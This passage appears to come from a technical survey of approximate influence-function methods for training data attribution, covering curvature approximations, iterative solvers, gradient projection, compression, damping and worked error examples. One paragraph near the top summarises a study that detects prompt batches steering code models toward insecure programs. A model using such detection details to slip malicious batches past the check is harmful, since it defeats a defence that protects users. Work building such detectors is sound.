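*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results from a similar removal test on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The study used EK-FAC to find fine-tuning examples that affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting the selected 2.5% of the data, or doubling its weight, had unstable effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses in the same examples changed the behaviour more than rewriting random examples did. The ranking had therefore found examples that matter to the behaviour, but the scores did not reliably predict the effect of removing them. The two studies differ in model size, in the behaviour tested, and in whether the models were trained from scratch or fine-tuned, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to EK-FAC alone.

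Some applications need less accuracy. *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (Quinzan, Munir and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a batch of prompts is leading a code model to write insecure programs. The method measures how far each generated response would shift the parameters and compares the batch with harmless prompts. For each MLP weight matrix, it keeps only the smaller Kronecker factor and skips the eigenvalue correction. If the discarded factor is four times as wide, this avoids about 98% of the computation needed to invert both. The models' training data are undisclosed, so the curvature is estimated from a public collection of code. On three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the detector reached an AUROC of up to 0.98 when enough of the batch was malicious, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But the detector only has to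 distinguish groups of prompts, so its success is not evidence that such a reduced matrix ranks individual training examples correctly.

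## Solving iteratively or projecting the gradients

K-FAC and EK-FAC replace the Gauss-Newton matrix G with one that is easier to invert, and running them for longer does not remove the resulting error. An iterative solver keeps G and approximates the vector (G + λI)⁻¹q step by step, so its error shrinks as it runs. Projection methods project every gradient onto fewer dimensions, which makes the matrix small enough to invert exactly. DataInf approximates the inverse with a simple formula, and Bayesian influence functions estimate scores by sampling, without inverting a matrix.

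### Conjugate gradients and LiSSA

The vector x = A⁻¹q, where A = G + λI, minimises the quadratic ½x·Ax − q·x, whose gradient is Ax − q. Conjugate gradients and LiSSA both minimise this quadratic using only products of A with vectors.

Conjugate gradients starts from x = 0, with a residual r = q and a search direction d = q, and repeats three steps:

1. Move x along d by r·r/(d·Ad), the distance that minimises the quadratic along that line.
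2. Subtract the same multiple of Ad from r, so that r again equals q − Ax.
3. Set the new direction to the new r plus a multiple of the old d. The multiple is the new value of r·r divided by the old one.

The third step ensures that later moves do not undo earlier ones. In exact arithmetic, the algorithm finishes after as many iterations as A has distinct eigenvalues. This guarantee requires the same A at every iteration, so each multiplication by A requires a pass over the whole training set. If we estimate G from a different mini-batch each time, the guarantee no longer holds, and conjugate gradients tends to perform poorly.

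LiSSA copes better with mini-batches. Writing G̃ for the estimate of G from the current batch, each step is

x ← x − α(G̃x + λx − q),

which is gradient descent on the same quadratic with step size α. Starting from zero with the full G, J steps give α times the sum of (I − αA)ʲq for j from 0 to J − 1. This is the matrix version of the geometric series for 1/a, called the Neumann series. It converges to A⁻¹q if α is below one over the largest eigenvalue of A. LiSSA averages several runs to reduce the noise from the batches.

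LiSSA converges slowly in directions where G has small eigenvalues. Along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue σ, J steps from zero reach a fraction 1 − (1 − α(σ + λ))ᴶ of the correct value. If the largest eigenvalue is 10 and λ is 0.01, α can be 0.09. After 100 steps, LiSSA is then within 0.01% of the correct value along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, but has reached only 9% of it along one with eigenvalue 0, where reaching 90% takes about 2,600 steps. By the standard convergence bound, conjugate gradients would reduce its overall error by 90% in about 50 steps, though each step requires a full pass over the data.

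*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that stopping LiSSA early, after J steps of size α, is roughly equivalent to adding 1/(αJ) to the damping. In this example, 100 steps add 0.11, so if λ was set to 0.01, the effective damping is about twelve times as large as intended. Running to convergence can take thousands of steps per query. The step size also needs tuning. In tests on four small tasks, the accuracy of the scores was very sensitive to the step size, and the best value ranged from 0.01 to 1.

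### Using EK-FAC to speed up the solver

The same paper, by Andrew Wang, Elisa Nguyen and colleagues, introduces ASTRA, which combines LiSSA's iteration with EK-FAC. Writing K for the EK-FAC approximation of G, each step is

x ← x − α(K + λ'I)⁻¹(G̃x + λx − q),

where λ' is a separate damping constant for K. The iteration starts from the EK-FAC answer, (K + λ'I)⁻¹q, and corrects it using products with the actual G. A multiplier like (K + λ'I)⁻¹ is called a preconditioner. It enlarges the steps in directions that EK-FAC estimates to be flat, so progress no longer depends on how a direction's curvature compares with the largest eigenvalue. It depends instead on how well EK-FAC estimated the curvature.

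For the earlier layer with two inputs and one output, EK-FAC gave a score of −2.4 instead of the true score of zero because it had the wrong eigenvectors. With α = 0.5 and both damping constants at 0.1, one ASTRA step halves the error to −1.2, and 50 steps reduce it to −0.07.

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on small regression and image networks and on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. It usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and a step size of 0.01 worked for all four tasks on which they compared ASTRA with LiSSA's iteration. With the same damping for both methods, ASTRA had a higher linear datamodelling score (LDS) than EK-FAC in almost every setting. Its LDS reached about 0.5 in many settings, and often about 0.6 after averaging scores over several trained models. The largest gain over EK-FAC was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where the LDS with averaging rose from 0.25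 to 0.6. EK-FAC makes additional assumptions for convolutional layers, so the gain may be smaller for transformers.

These results are compatible with those of Bae and colleagues, who found that solver error is small, because they measured the error of LiSSA, whereas ASTRA removes the error of EK-FAC. ASTRA needs a few hundred extra mini-batch products per query, which is little computation compared with scanning a large training set.

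### Projecting gradients before inverting

Random projection multiplies every gradient by a random matrix Π with k rows and one column per parameter, where k is far smaller than the number of parameters. The projected score is

(Πq)·(ΠGΠᵀ + λI)⁻¹·(Πg),

so the matrix to invert is only k × k. If the curvature matrix is an average of gradient outer products, we can compute its projected version from the projected gradients alone. A program can therefore store only the short gradients and reuse them for later queries. Storage takes k numbers per example, and building and inverting the matrix takes on the order of nk² + k³ operations.

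*TRAK* derives its score from logistic regression, where a standard formula gives the approximate effect of removing one example. It treats a neural classifier as linear around its trained parameters, which turns the gradient of a logit into the input features of a logistic regression. It then projects these gradients and applies the formula. If φᵢ is the projected gradient for training example i, φ that of the query, and pᵢ the probability of the correct label, the score in the form given by *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) is

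φ·(Σⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ)⁻¹·φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ).

The full formula also weights each φⱼφⱼᵀ by pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) and divides the score by one minus the example's leverage, but *TRAK* found that leaving these out did not make the scores less predictive. A positive TRAK score means that removing the example would lower the logit. Because the matrix contains gradients of the logit, it lacks the squared errors that distort the empirical Fisher. Versions that use loss gradients, as in the diffusion-model experiment, contain them. *TRAK* reports that combining scores from a handful of models matches the accuracy of methods that train thousands of models, with 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

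A dense projection matrix is too large to use with a language model. Projecting the gradient of a single 4,096 × 4,096 layer to 4,096 numbers would take a matrix with 69 billion entries. A layer's gradient is already a matrix, so LoGra and TrackStar, two methods for language models, multiply it by one small random matrix on the input side and another on the output side. Reducing each side from 4,096 to 64 also leaves 4,096 numbers, but the two random matrices together have only about 520,000 entries. An implementation can project the activations and output gradients before multiplying them together, so it never has to form the full weight gradient.

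LoGra and TrackStar then invert a damped matrix of projected gradients separately for each layer. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes this matrix as a Gauss-Newton approximation. But if the gradients use the training labels, the matrix is an empirical Fisher and has the weaknesses described earlier.

### How many dimensions are enough

Researchers usually justify random projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that the projection approximately preserves distances between a fixed set of vectors. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) points out that this does not guarantee accurate influence scores, because projection also changes the matrix we invert.

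A two-parameter example shows how projection can distort influence scores. Let G have curvature 1 along the first parameter and 0.01 along the second, and let Π add the two entries of a gradient. If the query and training gradients are both (0, 1), the undamped score before projection is 100. After projection, each gradient is 1 and the projected matrix ΠGΠᵀ is 1.01, so the score is about 0.99. Gradients of (1, 0) and (0, 1) also give about 0.99 after projection, although their score before projection is 0.

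Hu and colleagues prove that, without damping, projection preserves every score between gradients in the range of G (the directions in which G has curvature) if and only if Π maps no two different vectors in that range to the same point. This requires k to be at least the rank of G. With a smaller k, no bound on the relative error can hold for all gradients. When a model has more parameters than training examples, the rank of the empirical Fisher is usually close to n, the number of examples, so an exact projection needs about n dimensions.

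The matrix in undamped TRAK is a sum of n outer products, so it has an inverse only if the projection dimension k is at most n. Reproducing the unprojected score exactly requires k to be about n or more, so k would have to be about n. But at k = n the score would be of little use, because self-influence would be the same for every example apart from the factor 1 − pᵢ, as with the undamped empirical Fisher. TRAK's accuracy therefore cannot come from reproducing the unprojected score. A more likely explanation is that projecting to fewer dimensions acts as a kind of damping, which might also explain why adding dimensions does not always improve TRAK.

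With explicit damping, the requirement depends on the effective dimension of G instead of its rank. The effective dimension is

d(λ) = Σⱼ σⱼ/(σⱼ + λ),

where σⱼ are the eigenvalues of G. An eigenvalue far above λ contributes almost 1, and one far below λ contributes almost 0. The table works this out for a matrix with five eigenvalues.

| Eigenvalue | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
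| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| **Effective dimension** | **1.5** | **2.5** | **3.5** |

The rank is 5 throughout, but with heavier damping the projection has to preserve the curvature in fewer directions. In the other directions, λ is much larger than the curvature both before and after projection, so even large relative errors in the curvature barely change the inverse.

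The theorem states that if k is at least a constant times (d(λ) + log(1/δ))/ε², then with probability at least 1 − δ every pair of gradients in the range of G satisfies

|projected score − damped score| ≤ ε · √(q·G⁻¹·q) · √(g·G⁻¹·g),

where G⁻¹ is the pseudoinverse if G is singular. They also prove that no smaller order of k is enough for every matrix if Π is Gaussian.

The right-hand side contains undamped self-influences, which can be much larger than the damped score. For a unit gradient along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.001, the undamped self-influence is 1,000, while the damped one at λ = 0.1 is 9.9. An ε of 0.01 then allows an error of 10, about as large as the damped score. The guarantee is therefore strong for high-curvature directions but weak for flat ones.

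Query gradients can also have components outside the range of the empirical Fisher. Without projection, such a component contributes nothing to a training example's score. Projection mixes it with the directions in the range, adding an error the researchers call leakage. Their bound on leakage again requires k to be on the order of the rank, but in their experiments leakage shrank quickly as k grew.

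Those experiments used 5,000 training images and three small models. Hu and colleagues found that a k of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was sufficient, which saves space only if the effective dimension is well below the rank. They recommend using a large k to choose the λ with the best LDS on validation queries, then finding how small k can be at that λ. Choosing λ to minimise the projection error would be a mistake, because heavier damping always makes projection easier, while an intermediate λ usually predicted retraining best.

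This distinction also explains why ASTRA's results don't contradict the theorem. Under the theorem, projection can safely lose directions whose curvature is far below λ. Wang and colleagues found that removing low-curvature directions from their scores lowered the LDS substantially, but they had used a small λ of 0.0001 to make the effect visible. The theorem compares the projected score only with the damped score at the user's chosen λ, so if λ is too large, the projection can closely match a poor score.

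In theory, two-sided projections like those of LoGra and TrackStar need more dimensions. For a K-FAC curvature matrix, each side needs a number of dimensions proportional to 1/ε², so the total grows as 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Hu and colleagues leave the extension to EK-FAC as an open problem.

### Compressing the stored gradients

Reading stored projected gradients from disk can take longer than calculating the scores. Li and colleagues found that loading the gradients took 96% of LoGra's query time for GPT-2 with 233,000 training sequences. Their method, LoRIF, uses two low-rank approximations to reduce storage and memory use.

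LoRIF first approximates each projected gradient matrix by a product of two thin matrices. For a 64 × 64 matrix, a rank-1 approximation stores 128 numbers instead of 4,096. To compute the inverse, LoRIF then keeps only the directions with the r largest singular values across the whole collection of projected gradients, which avoids forming a matrix with as many rows as a projected gradient has entries. It treats the other directions as having no curvature, so the damped inverse there is 1/λ.

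The saved space can make room for a larger projection. The table shows some of the results on GPT-2. The second column gives the factor by which the projection shrinks each side of a weight matrix, and the times are for a batch of 487 queries.

| Method | Shrink factor | Rank kept per gradient | LDS | Storage | Query time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | none | full | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
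| LoGra | 8 | full | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra | 16 | full | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF | 4 | 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| Gradient dot product | 8 | full | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |

LoRIF with rank 1 nearly matches LoGra's LDS with about a ninth of the storage. EK-FAC is still the most accurate, but it recomputes the training gradients for each batch of queries. The last row shows that leaving out the inverse, with the same projection, reduces the LDS from 0.312 to 0.058.

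Li and colleagues used a weaker test for the larger models, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and the 70-billion-parameter Apertus, because retraining them would have taken too much computation. This test, the tail-patch score, measures how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raises the probability of the query's text. On OLMo 3, LoRIF scored 0.99% with 647 GiB of storage, while LoGra scored 0.55% with 1,639 GiB. This shows that the retrieved examples can teach the model the query text, but not that the model learned it from them.

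Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, a paper from September 2026, compress much further by replacing random directions with chosen ones. Their method, EOGP, works on each layer in three steps:

1. Rotate each gradient into the EK-FAC eigenvectors, keep the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues, and divide each by √(eigenvalue + λ). After the same treatment of the query gradient, the influence score is a plain inner product.
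2. Use principal component analysis of the training gradients to choose a smaller set of directions within that space. This partly corrects EK-FAC's rotation.
3. Store only the sign of each resulting coordinate, plus one number per layer for their average size.

For example, the coordinates (3, −1, 2) become the signs (+, −, +) and a scale of 2. The query gradient keeps its full precision, so a query of (1, 0, 1) gives a score of 4 instead of 5. With one bit per coordinate, the same storage holds about 16 times as many coordinates as it would with 16-bit numbers. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the one-bit version ranked the top examples almost as well as the 16-bit version with the same number of coordinates.

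On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 kilobytes per training example had a higher LDS than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method with 1,536 kilobytes. At 384 kilobytes, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC, which would store 162 megabytes of gradients per example. For a 32-billion-parameter model, one EOGP configuration needs about 116 kilobytes per example instead of 62 gigabytes. It also needs about a gigabyte of shared data for each weight matrix.

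The tests on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters measured agreement with EK-FAC's rankings rather than with the results of retraining. This favours EOGP because it builds its directions from EK-FAC. Heo and colleagues partly address this by giving two competing methods the same EK-FAC rescaling, and EOGP still did better. On GPT-2, settings that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also tended to have a higher LDS, but this may not hold for larger models.

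### DataInf: averaging the inverses

Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *DataInf*, avoid both iteration and projection. They start from the damped empirical Fisher for one layer and swap the order of averaging and inverting:

((1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

Each matrix on the right has curvature ‖gᵢ‖² + λ along gᵢ and λ in every other direction. The Sherman–Morrison formula gives its inverse as

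(gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) · (I − gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)).

Averaging these inverses and multiplying by the query and training gradients gives the layer's contribution to the score:

(1/λ) · [q·g − (1/n) Σᵢ (q·gᵢ)(gᵢ·g)/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)].

The first term is a dot product of gradients, and the second corrects for curvature. The method uses only inner products, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to n times the number of parameters, and it doesn't need to store a curvature matrix.

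The swap can remove almost all the curvature information. Suppose a layer has 1,000 training gradients of length 1, all at right angles to each other, and λ = 0.0001. The empirical Fisher has curvature 1/1,000 along each gradient, so the true damped inverse is 1/0.0011 ≈ 909 along each gradient and 10,000 in directions orthogonal to all of them. In DataInf's average, the value along any one gradient combines about 1 from that gradient's own example with 10,000 from each of the other 999. The average is therefore about 9,990 along each gradient, nearly the same as the 10,000 elsewhere, which makes DataInf close to a plain dot product divided by λ.

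DataInf preserves the ranking in this example because all the data directions have the same curvature. If 900 of the examples instead share one gradient direction and each of the other 100 has its own, the true inverse is 1.1 along the shared direction and 909 along the others, while DataInf gives about 1,001 and 9,990. For a query gradient with a component of 1 along the shared direction and 0.05 along one of the rare directions, the true scores are 1.1 for a common example and 45 for the example with that rare direction. DataInf gives about 1,001 and 500, which reverses their order.

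DataInf subtracts an average of gᵢgᵢᵀ/(λ + ‖gᵢ‖²) from the identity. Each term has a trace below 1, so the eigenvalues of the average sum to less than 1. DataInf can therefore reduce the inverse by 10% or more in at most nine independent directions per layer. It works best when a few directions dominate the gradients.

Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the swap may cause significant errors. They prove that if the gradients and λ are bounded, the error in the inverse grows at most with the square of the number of parameters in the layer, and they note that this bound may be pessimistic. For a fixed λ, the error also cannot exceed 1/λ, however large the layer is, because neither inverse can have an eigenvalue above 1/λ. In the example with 1,000 orthogonal gradients, this limit is 10,000 and the actual error is about 9,081.

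Based on their theorem, they recommended DataInf for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that trains a pair of thin matrices for each layer instead of all its weights. They compared DataInf with the exact damped score on the language model RoBERTa-large, using LoRA matrices of rank 1, 2 and 4. DataInf correlated with the exact score significantly better than the plain dot product did, so real gradients can be more favourable to DataInf than orthogonal ones. The correlation generally fell as the rank rose. DataInf also beat LiSSA, but they ran LiSSA for only ten iterations, which may have left it far from convergence.

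In *HyperINF*, Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025) tested the approximation on random vectors, which are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. They built damped matrices from vectors with normally distributed entries and estimated the inverse multiplied by another random vector. DataInf's answers were far from the true values, as the orthogonal example would lead us to expect. LiSSA also failed unless the sample was large. But the version they describe has no adjustable step size, so it diverges whenever the largest eigenvalue exceeds 2. For such random matrices, this happens when there are fewer than about six vectors per dimension.

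HyperINF itself uses Schulz's iteration, which starts from a rough inverse X of a matrix A and repeats

X ← X(2I − AX).

Each step squares the error I − AX. If A and X are single numbers and AX starts at 0.5, its next values are 0.75, 0.94 and 0.996. In the random-vector test, this method reached a low error in fewer than 20 steps.

However, each step multiplies whole matrices, so Zhou and colleagues first make the matrix smaller. For a LoRA matrix with d rows and r columns, they replace the dr × dr curvature matrix with a d × d one by assuming that the gradient's columns are independent and identically distributed with mean zero. At rank 16, the smaller matrix takes 0.39% of the memory of the larger one. The random-vector test checks only the inversion, not this assumption, so HyperINF can accurately invert a matrix that approximates the Hessian poorly. DataInf is still used for LoRA fine-tuning,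 including in work on reward models.

### Bayesian influence functions

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over nearby parameters. The density at θ is proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) − (γ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖²),

so it favours parameters with a low training loss that are close to the trained model θ*. The constant γ controls how close they stay.

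If we multiply the loss on example i by a weight β, the derivative of the query's average value with respect to β, at β = 1, is minus the covariance between the query and that loss. Under the sign convention used here, the Bayesian influence function is therefore the covariance without the minus sign. If the query and the loss on an example rise and fall together as the parameters vary, removing the example should raise the query.

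For small movements around a minimum, the covariance is approximately (1/n) · q·(H + (γ/n)I)⁻¹·g, the damped influence score divided by n. In the earlier example of fitting a mean to 0, 0 and 3, with γ = 0, θ is normally distributed with mean 1 and variance 1/3. The covariance between θ and the loss on the 3 is −0.67, which exactly matches the influence estimate. If the query is instead the loss on a held-out 2, the covariance is 0.72, while the influence estimate is 0.67. The difference comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the usual formula ignores.

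Kreer and colleagues estimate the covariance using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows a mini-batch gradient, pulls the parameters back towards θ*, and adds random noise. At each sampled model they record the loss on every training example and query of interest, then calculate the covariances across the samples. The method works for any differentiable model and includes layers that EK-FAC implementations often leave out. It can also calculate the influence of every training token on every query token at once, because the model produces a separate loss for each token.

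On CIFAR-10, with a network of about 2 million parameters, the Bayesian method and EK-FAC had similar LDS values. The Bayesian method did slightly better when the set of training examples under study was small and slightly worse when it was large, but EK-FAC was about five times faster. On a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters, the Bayesian method had a lower LDS than EK-FAC, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling for language models. Better samplers might help, but the results also depend on γ and a temperature setting, and there is no established rule for choosing either.

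For larger language models, they compared only how much computation the methods needed. On the largest models in the Pythia family, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC with the same peak GPU memory. That test scored only 400 training sequences against 18 queries, so the initial fitting took up most of EK-FAC's running time. With 2,000 sampled models, the Bayesian method needs 2,000 forward passes per training sequence, which take roughly as much computation as 670 gradients. After fitting, EK-FAC needs about one gradient per sequence, so it would be far faster for searching millions of sequences.

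## How an error in the matrix changes the score

Let H denote the matrix we would invert with unlimited compute, which for a neural network is usually the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. Most of these methods compute a score with an approximation, Ĥ, instead. Both matrices have only positive eigenvalues. Ĥ can look very close to H and still give a score with the wrong sign, because inversion magnifies errors in directions with little curvature.

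### An exact formula for the error

Multiplying out Ĥ⁻¹(Ĥ − H)H⁻¹ gives H⁻¹ − Ĥ⁻¹. The error in the score is therefore

q·Ĥ⁻¹·g − q·H⁻¹·g = −q·Ĥ⁻¹(Ĥ − H)H⁻¹·g.

This holds exactly, however large the difference between the matrices. The difference is multiplied on one side by Ĥ⁻¹q and on the other by H⁻¹g, and both of these vectors are already stretched along low-curvature directions. If the matrices share their eigenvectors and have eigenvalues σ̂ⱼ and σⱼ, the error becomes

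−Σⱼ qⱼgⱼ(σ̂ⱼ − σⱼ)/(σ̂ⱼσⱼ),

where qⱼ and gⱼ are the components of the gradients along each eigenvector. Suppose Ĥ overestimates one eigenvalue by 0.01. If the true eigenvalue is 1, its multiplier in the score falls from 1 to 0.99. If the true eigenvalue is 0.01, the multiplier falls from 100 to 50, a change about 5,000 times as large.

When the eigenvectors also differ, the error includes cross terms that multiply the query's component in one direction by the training gradient's component in another. Because of these terms, EK-FAC gave a score of −2.4 to a pair of gradients whose true score was zero.

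Stopping an iterative solver early causes an error with a similar formula. After J steps of size α from zero, the score equals the exact score minus q·(I − αH)ᴶH⁻¹·g. *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) shows this for its own method, which simulates gradient steps. In its tests, agreement with retraining rose steeply over the first 200 steps and then levelled off.

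### How close the matrix has to be

Suppose that in every direction v, the curvature v·Ĥ·v is within a factor 1 ± ε of v·H·v. Let W be the symmetric matrix with W² = H⁻¹, and let S = WĤW. The eigenvalues of S then lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and

Ĥ⁻¹ − H⁻¹ = W(S⁻¹ − I)W.

No eigenvalue of S⁻¹ − I is larger in size than ε/(1 − ε), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

|score error| ≤ ε/(1 − ε) · √(q·H⁻¹·q) · √(g·H⁻¹·g).

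Hu and colleagues use the same argument to prove their projection theorem.

For self-influence, q and g are the same vector, so the right-hand side is ε/(1 − ε) times the score. With ε = 0.2, self-influence is off by at most 25% and cannot change sign. Searching for mislabelled examples by self-influence is therefore one of the safer uses of an approximate matrix.

This guarantee does not extend to a score between two different gradients. Dividing such a score by the two square roots gives a number c between −1 and 1, which is the cosine of the angle between the gradients after multiplication by W. The error bound is proportional to the product of the square roots, so if c is close to zero, the error can be many times the score. Because the eigenvalues of S⁻¹ lie between 1/(1 + ε) and 1/(1 − ε), the sign is certain to be right only if |c| is greater than ε.

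The bound describes the worst case, in which the matrix error lines up with both gradients. Errors unrelated to either gradient would partly cancel across many directions. *RelatIF* (2020) reports that using the Fisher matrix instead of the Hessian gives similar examples in practice. This suggests that the top of a ranking changes little, but scores near the middle are close to zero, so a small error can change their sign.

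### A score with the wrong sign

Take two directions in parameter space, with

H = diag(1, 0.01), Ĥ = diag(1, 0.02), q = (1, 0.1), g = (1, −0.15).

The true score is 1 − 0.015/0.01 = −0.5, so removing the example would lower the query. The approximate score is 1 − 0.015/0.02 = +0.25, which implies that removing it would raise the query. The sign changes, but the largest error in Ĥ is 0.01, or 1% of the largest eigenvalue of H. The self-influences stay positive, falling from 2 to 1.5 for q and from 3.25 to about 2.1 for g.

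An obvious check is to multiply Ĥ⁻¹q by H and compare the result with q, but this would not reveal how large the error is. The product is (1, 0.05) instead of (1, 0.1), a difference of only 5% of the length of q. Ĥ⁻¹q itself is (1, 5) and the correct vector is (1, 10), so the error e is (0, −5), which is half as long as the correct vector.

*Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (2022) measures the size of an error e by √(e·H·e), which does not change if we express the parameters in different units. The paper uses this measure to compare influence in a finite sample with influence in the whole population, but the measure also works for errors caused by an approximate matrix. In this example, the error's size is 0.5, or 35% of the correct vector's size by the same measure. Multiplying the error's size by √(g·H⁻¹·g) gives an upper bound of 0.90 on the score error,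 which is actually 0.75.

### Errors that change the ranking

A constant factor in Ĥ does not affect the ranking, so we should rescale Ĥ before judging how close it is to H. In the example, Ĥ is twice H in one direction, so ε = 1 and the bound is infinite. Dividing Ĥ by 1.5 brings it within a third of H in both directions. The cosine c is −0.20, whose magnitude is less than a third, so the bound correctly does not guarantee the sign.

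An error that varies by direction can change the ranking of the training examples. Suppose a second training example has the gradient (−0.3, 0). Its score is −0.3 under both matrices, so it ranks above the first example under H and below it under Ĥ. The ranking can also change if a layer-by-layer method overestimates the curvature of some layers more than others.

An error e in the vector Ĥ⁻¹q changes the score of example i by e·gᵢ. Every score for that query uses the same vector, so the error affects the whole ranking. In the example, a thousand near-copies of the first document would each gain 0.75, so the sum of their scores would be off by 750. At an exact minimum the training gradients sum to zero, so the errors do too, with some scores raised and others lowered. If e points along the correct vector, the ranking for that query stays the same, but its scores are no longer comparable with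 those of other queries.

Compressing the training gradients has a different effect, because it gives each stored gradient its own error. Those errors can partly cancel when we add up the scores of a large group of training examples.

### Damping reduces the error by changing the score

Adding λ to every eigenvalue gives the damped score Σⱼ qⱼgⱼ/(σⱼ + λ). As λ grows, the weights for the smallest eigenvalues change first, from 1/σⱼ to about 1/λ. Once λ is far above the largest eigenvalue, every direction has nearly the same weight, and the score is close to the dot product q·g divided by λ. The table shows this for the two-direction example, with λ added to both matrices.

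| Damping λ | Score with H | Score with Ĥ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.005 | −0.005 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

When λ rises just above 0.005, the two matrices begin to give scores with the same sign, but the undamped score has the opposite sign. Two curvature matrices that give the same ranking under heavy damping may therefore both predict the effects of retraining poorly.

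Damping limits the relative error in the matrix. If the undamped matrices differ by at most δ in any direction and H has no negative eigenvalues, the damped matrices agree within a factor of 1 ± δ/λ, where λ is the damping strength. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, they agree within 10%. An estimate of the residual term R, the part of the Hessian that Gauss-Newton drops, can therefore give a bound on the scores.

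Besides the matrix error, two considerations affect how much damping to use. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) describes damping as a trust region, which keeps the parameters close enough to the trained model for a quadratic approximation of the loss to be accurate. But heavy damping also removes a benefit of the inverse, which reduces the weight of directions that broadly perturb the model and so, according to *Steering by Influence*, favours influence specific to the concept being studied.

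### Choosing λ

The simplest rule is to set λ to a fixed constant. Like Koh and Liang, Epifano and colleagues used 0.01, because their iterative solver might not converge if the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. But the effect of a constant depends on the scale of the curvature. If a program sums the loss over 1,000 examples instead of averaging it, every eigenvalue becomes 1,000 times larger, and the same λ is a thousandth as large relative to them.

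In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), a different team from the developers of ASTRA, studied how much hyperparameter choices such as λ matter. Their default values of λ, from earlier work, were 0.01 for conjugate gradients, 0.001 for LiSSA and LoGra, 0.00001 for explicit inversion and zero for TRAK. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.01 with conjugate gradients tripled the linear datamodelling score (LDS) in one setting.

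They also found that TRAK and LoGra become more sensitive to damping as the number of projected dimensions grows. With 8,192 dimensions, TRAK did poorly when the damping λ was low, but the extra dimensions improved its LDS when λ was tuned. This explains why adding dimensions could make TRAK worse, as seen earlier.

Setting λ from the eigenvalues avoids the problem of scale. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* sets λ to a tenth of each layer's mean eigenvalue, so rescaling a layer's weights does not change its contribution to the score. However, a few large eigenvalues can dominate the mean. In the two-direction example, the rule gives λ = 0.05, which leaves the low-curvature direction with only a sixth of its undamped weight. Wang and colleagues tried setting λ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues, but none of the five quantiles they tested, from 10%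 to 90%, worked consistently across models.

The most direct way to choose λ is to keep the value with the best LDS on validation queries. The retrained models do not depend on λ, so we can use the same set to test every candidate. But even one set may require too much computation for a large model. Wang and colleagues used 50 retrained models for each LDS in their sensitivity study.

They therefore propose a rule that needs no retraining. Writing F̂ for the empirical Fisher matrix, they compute

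tₖ = q·(F̂ + λI)⁻ᵏF̂·q for k = 1, 2, 3, and ξ = t₂/√(t₁t₃),

then choose the λ for which ξ, averaged over a sample of queries, is closest to 0.5. The indicator ξ lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when λ is so large that all the directions that matter to the query have nearly the same weight, and lower when the weights are very uneven. Using H as the curvature matrix in the two-direction example, ξ is 0.20 without damping, 0.34 at λ = 0.01, 0.50 at 0.02 and 0.96 at 0.1. Each query requires two damped solves for each candidate λ.

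The theory behind the rule is incomplete. Wang and colleagues prove that, under technical assumptions, a measure closely related to the LDS rises as λ increases from zero. They also prove that this measure keeps rising as long as ξ is below a certain quantity, but computing that quantity would require retraining. The rule uses a threshold of 0.5 instead because that value worked in experiments, though 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

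The rule was tested in six settings, ranging from logistic regression on handwritten digits to a transformer trained on piano music, using both empirical Fisher scores and TRAK. The chosen λ generally gave a much better LDS than no damping, and often one close to the best available. The rule is therefore a sensible starting point when retraining is impractical, although the tests did not cover EK-FAC or a language model.

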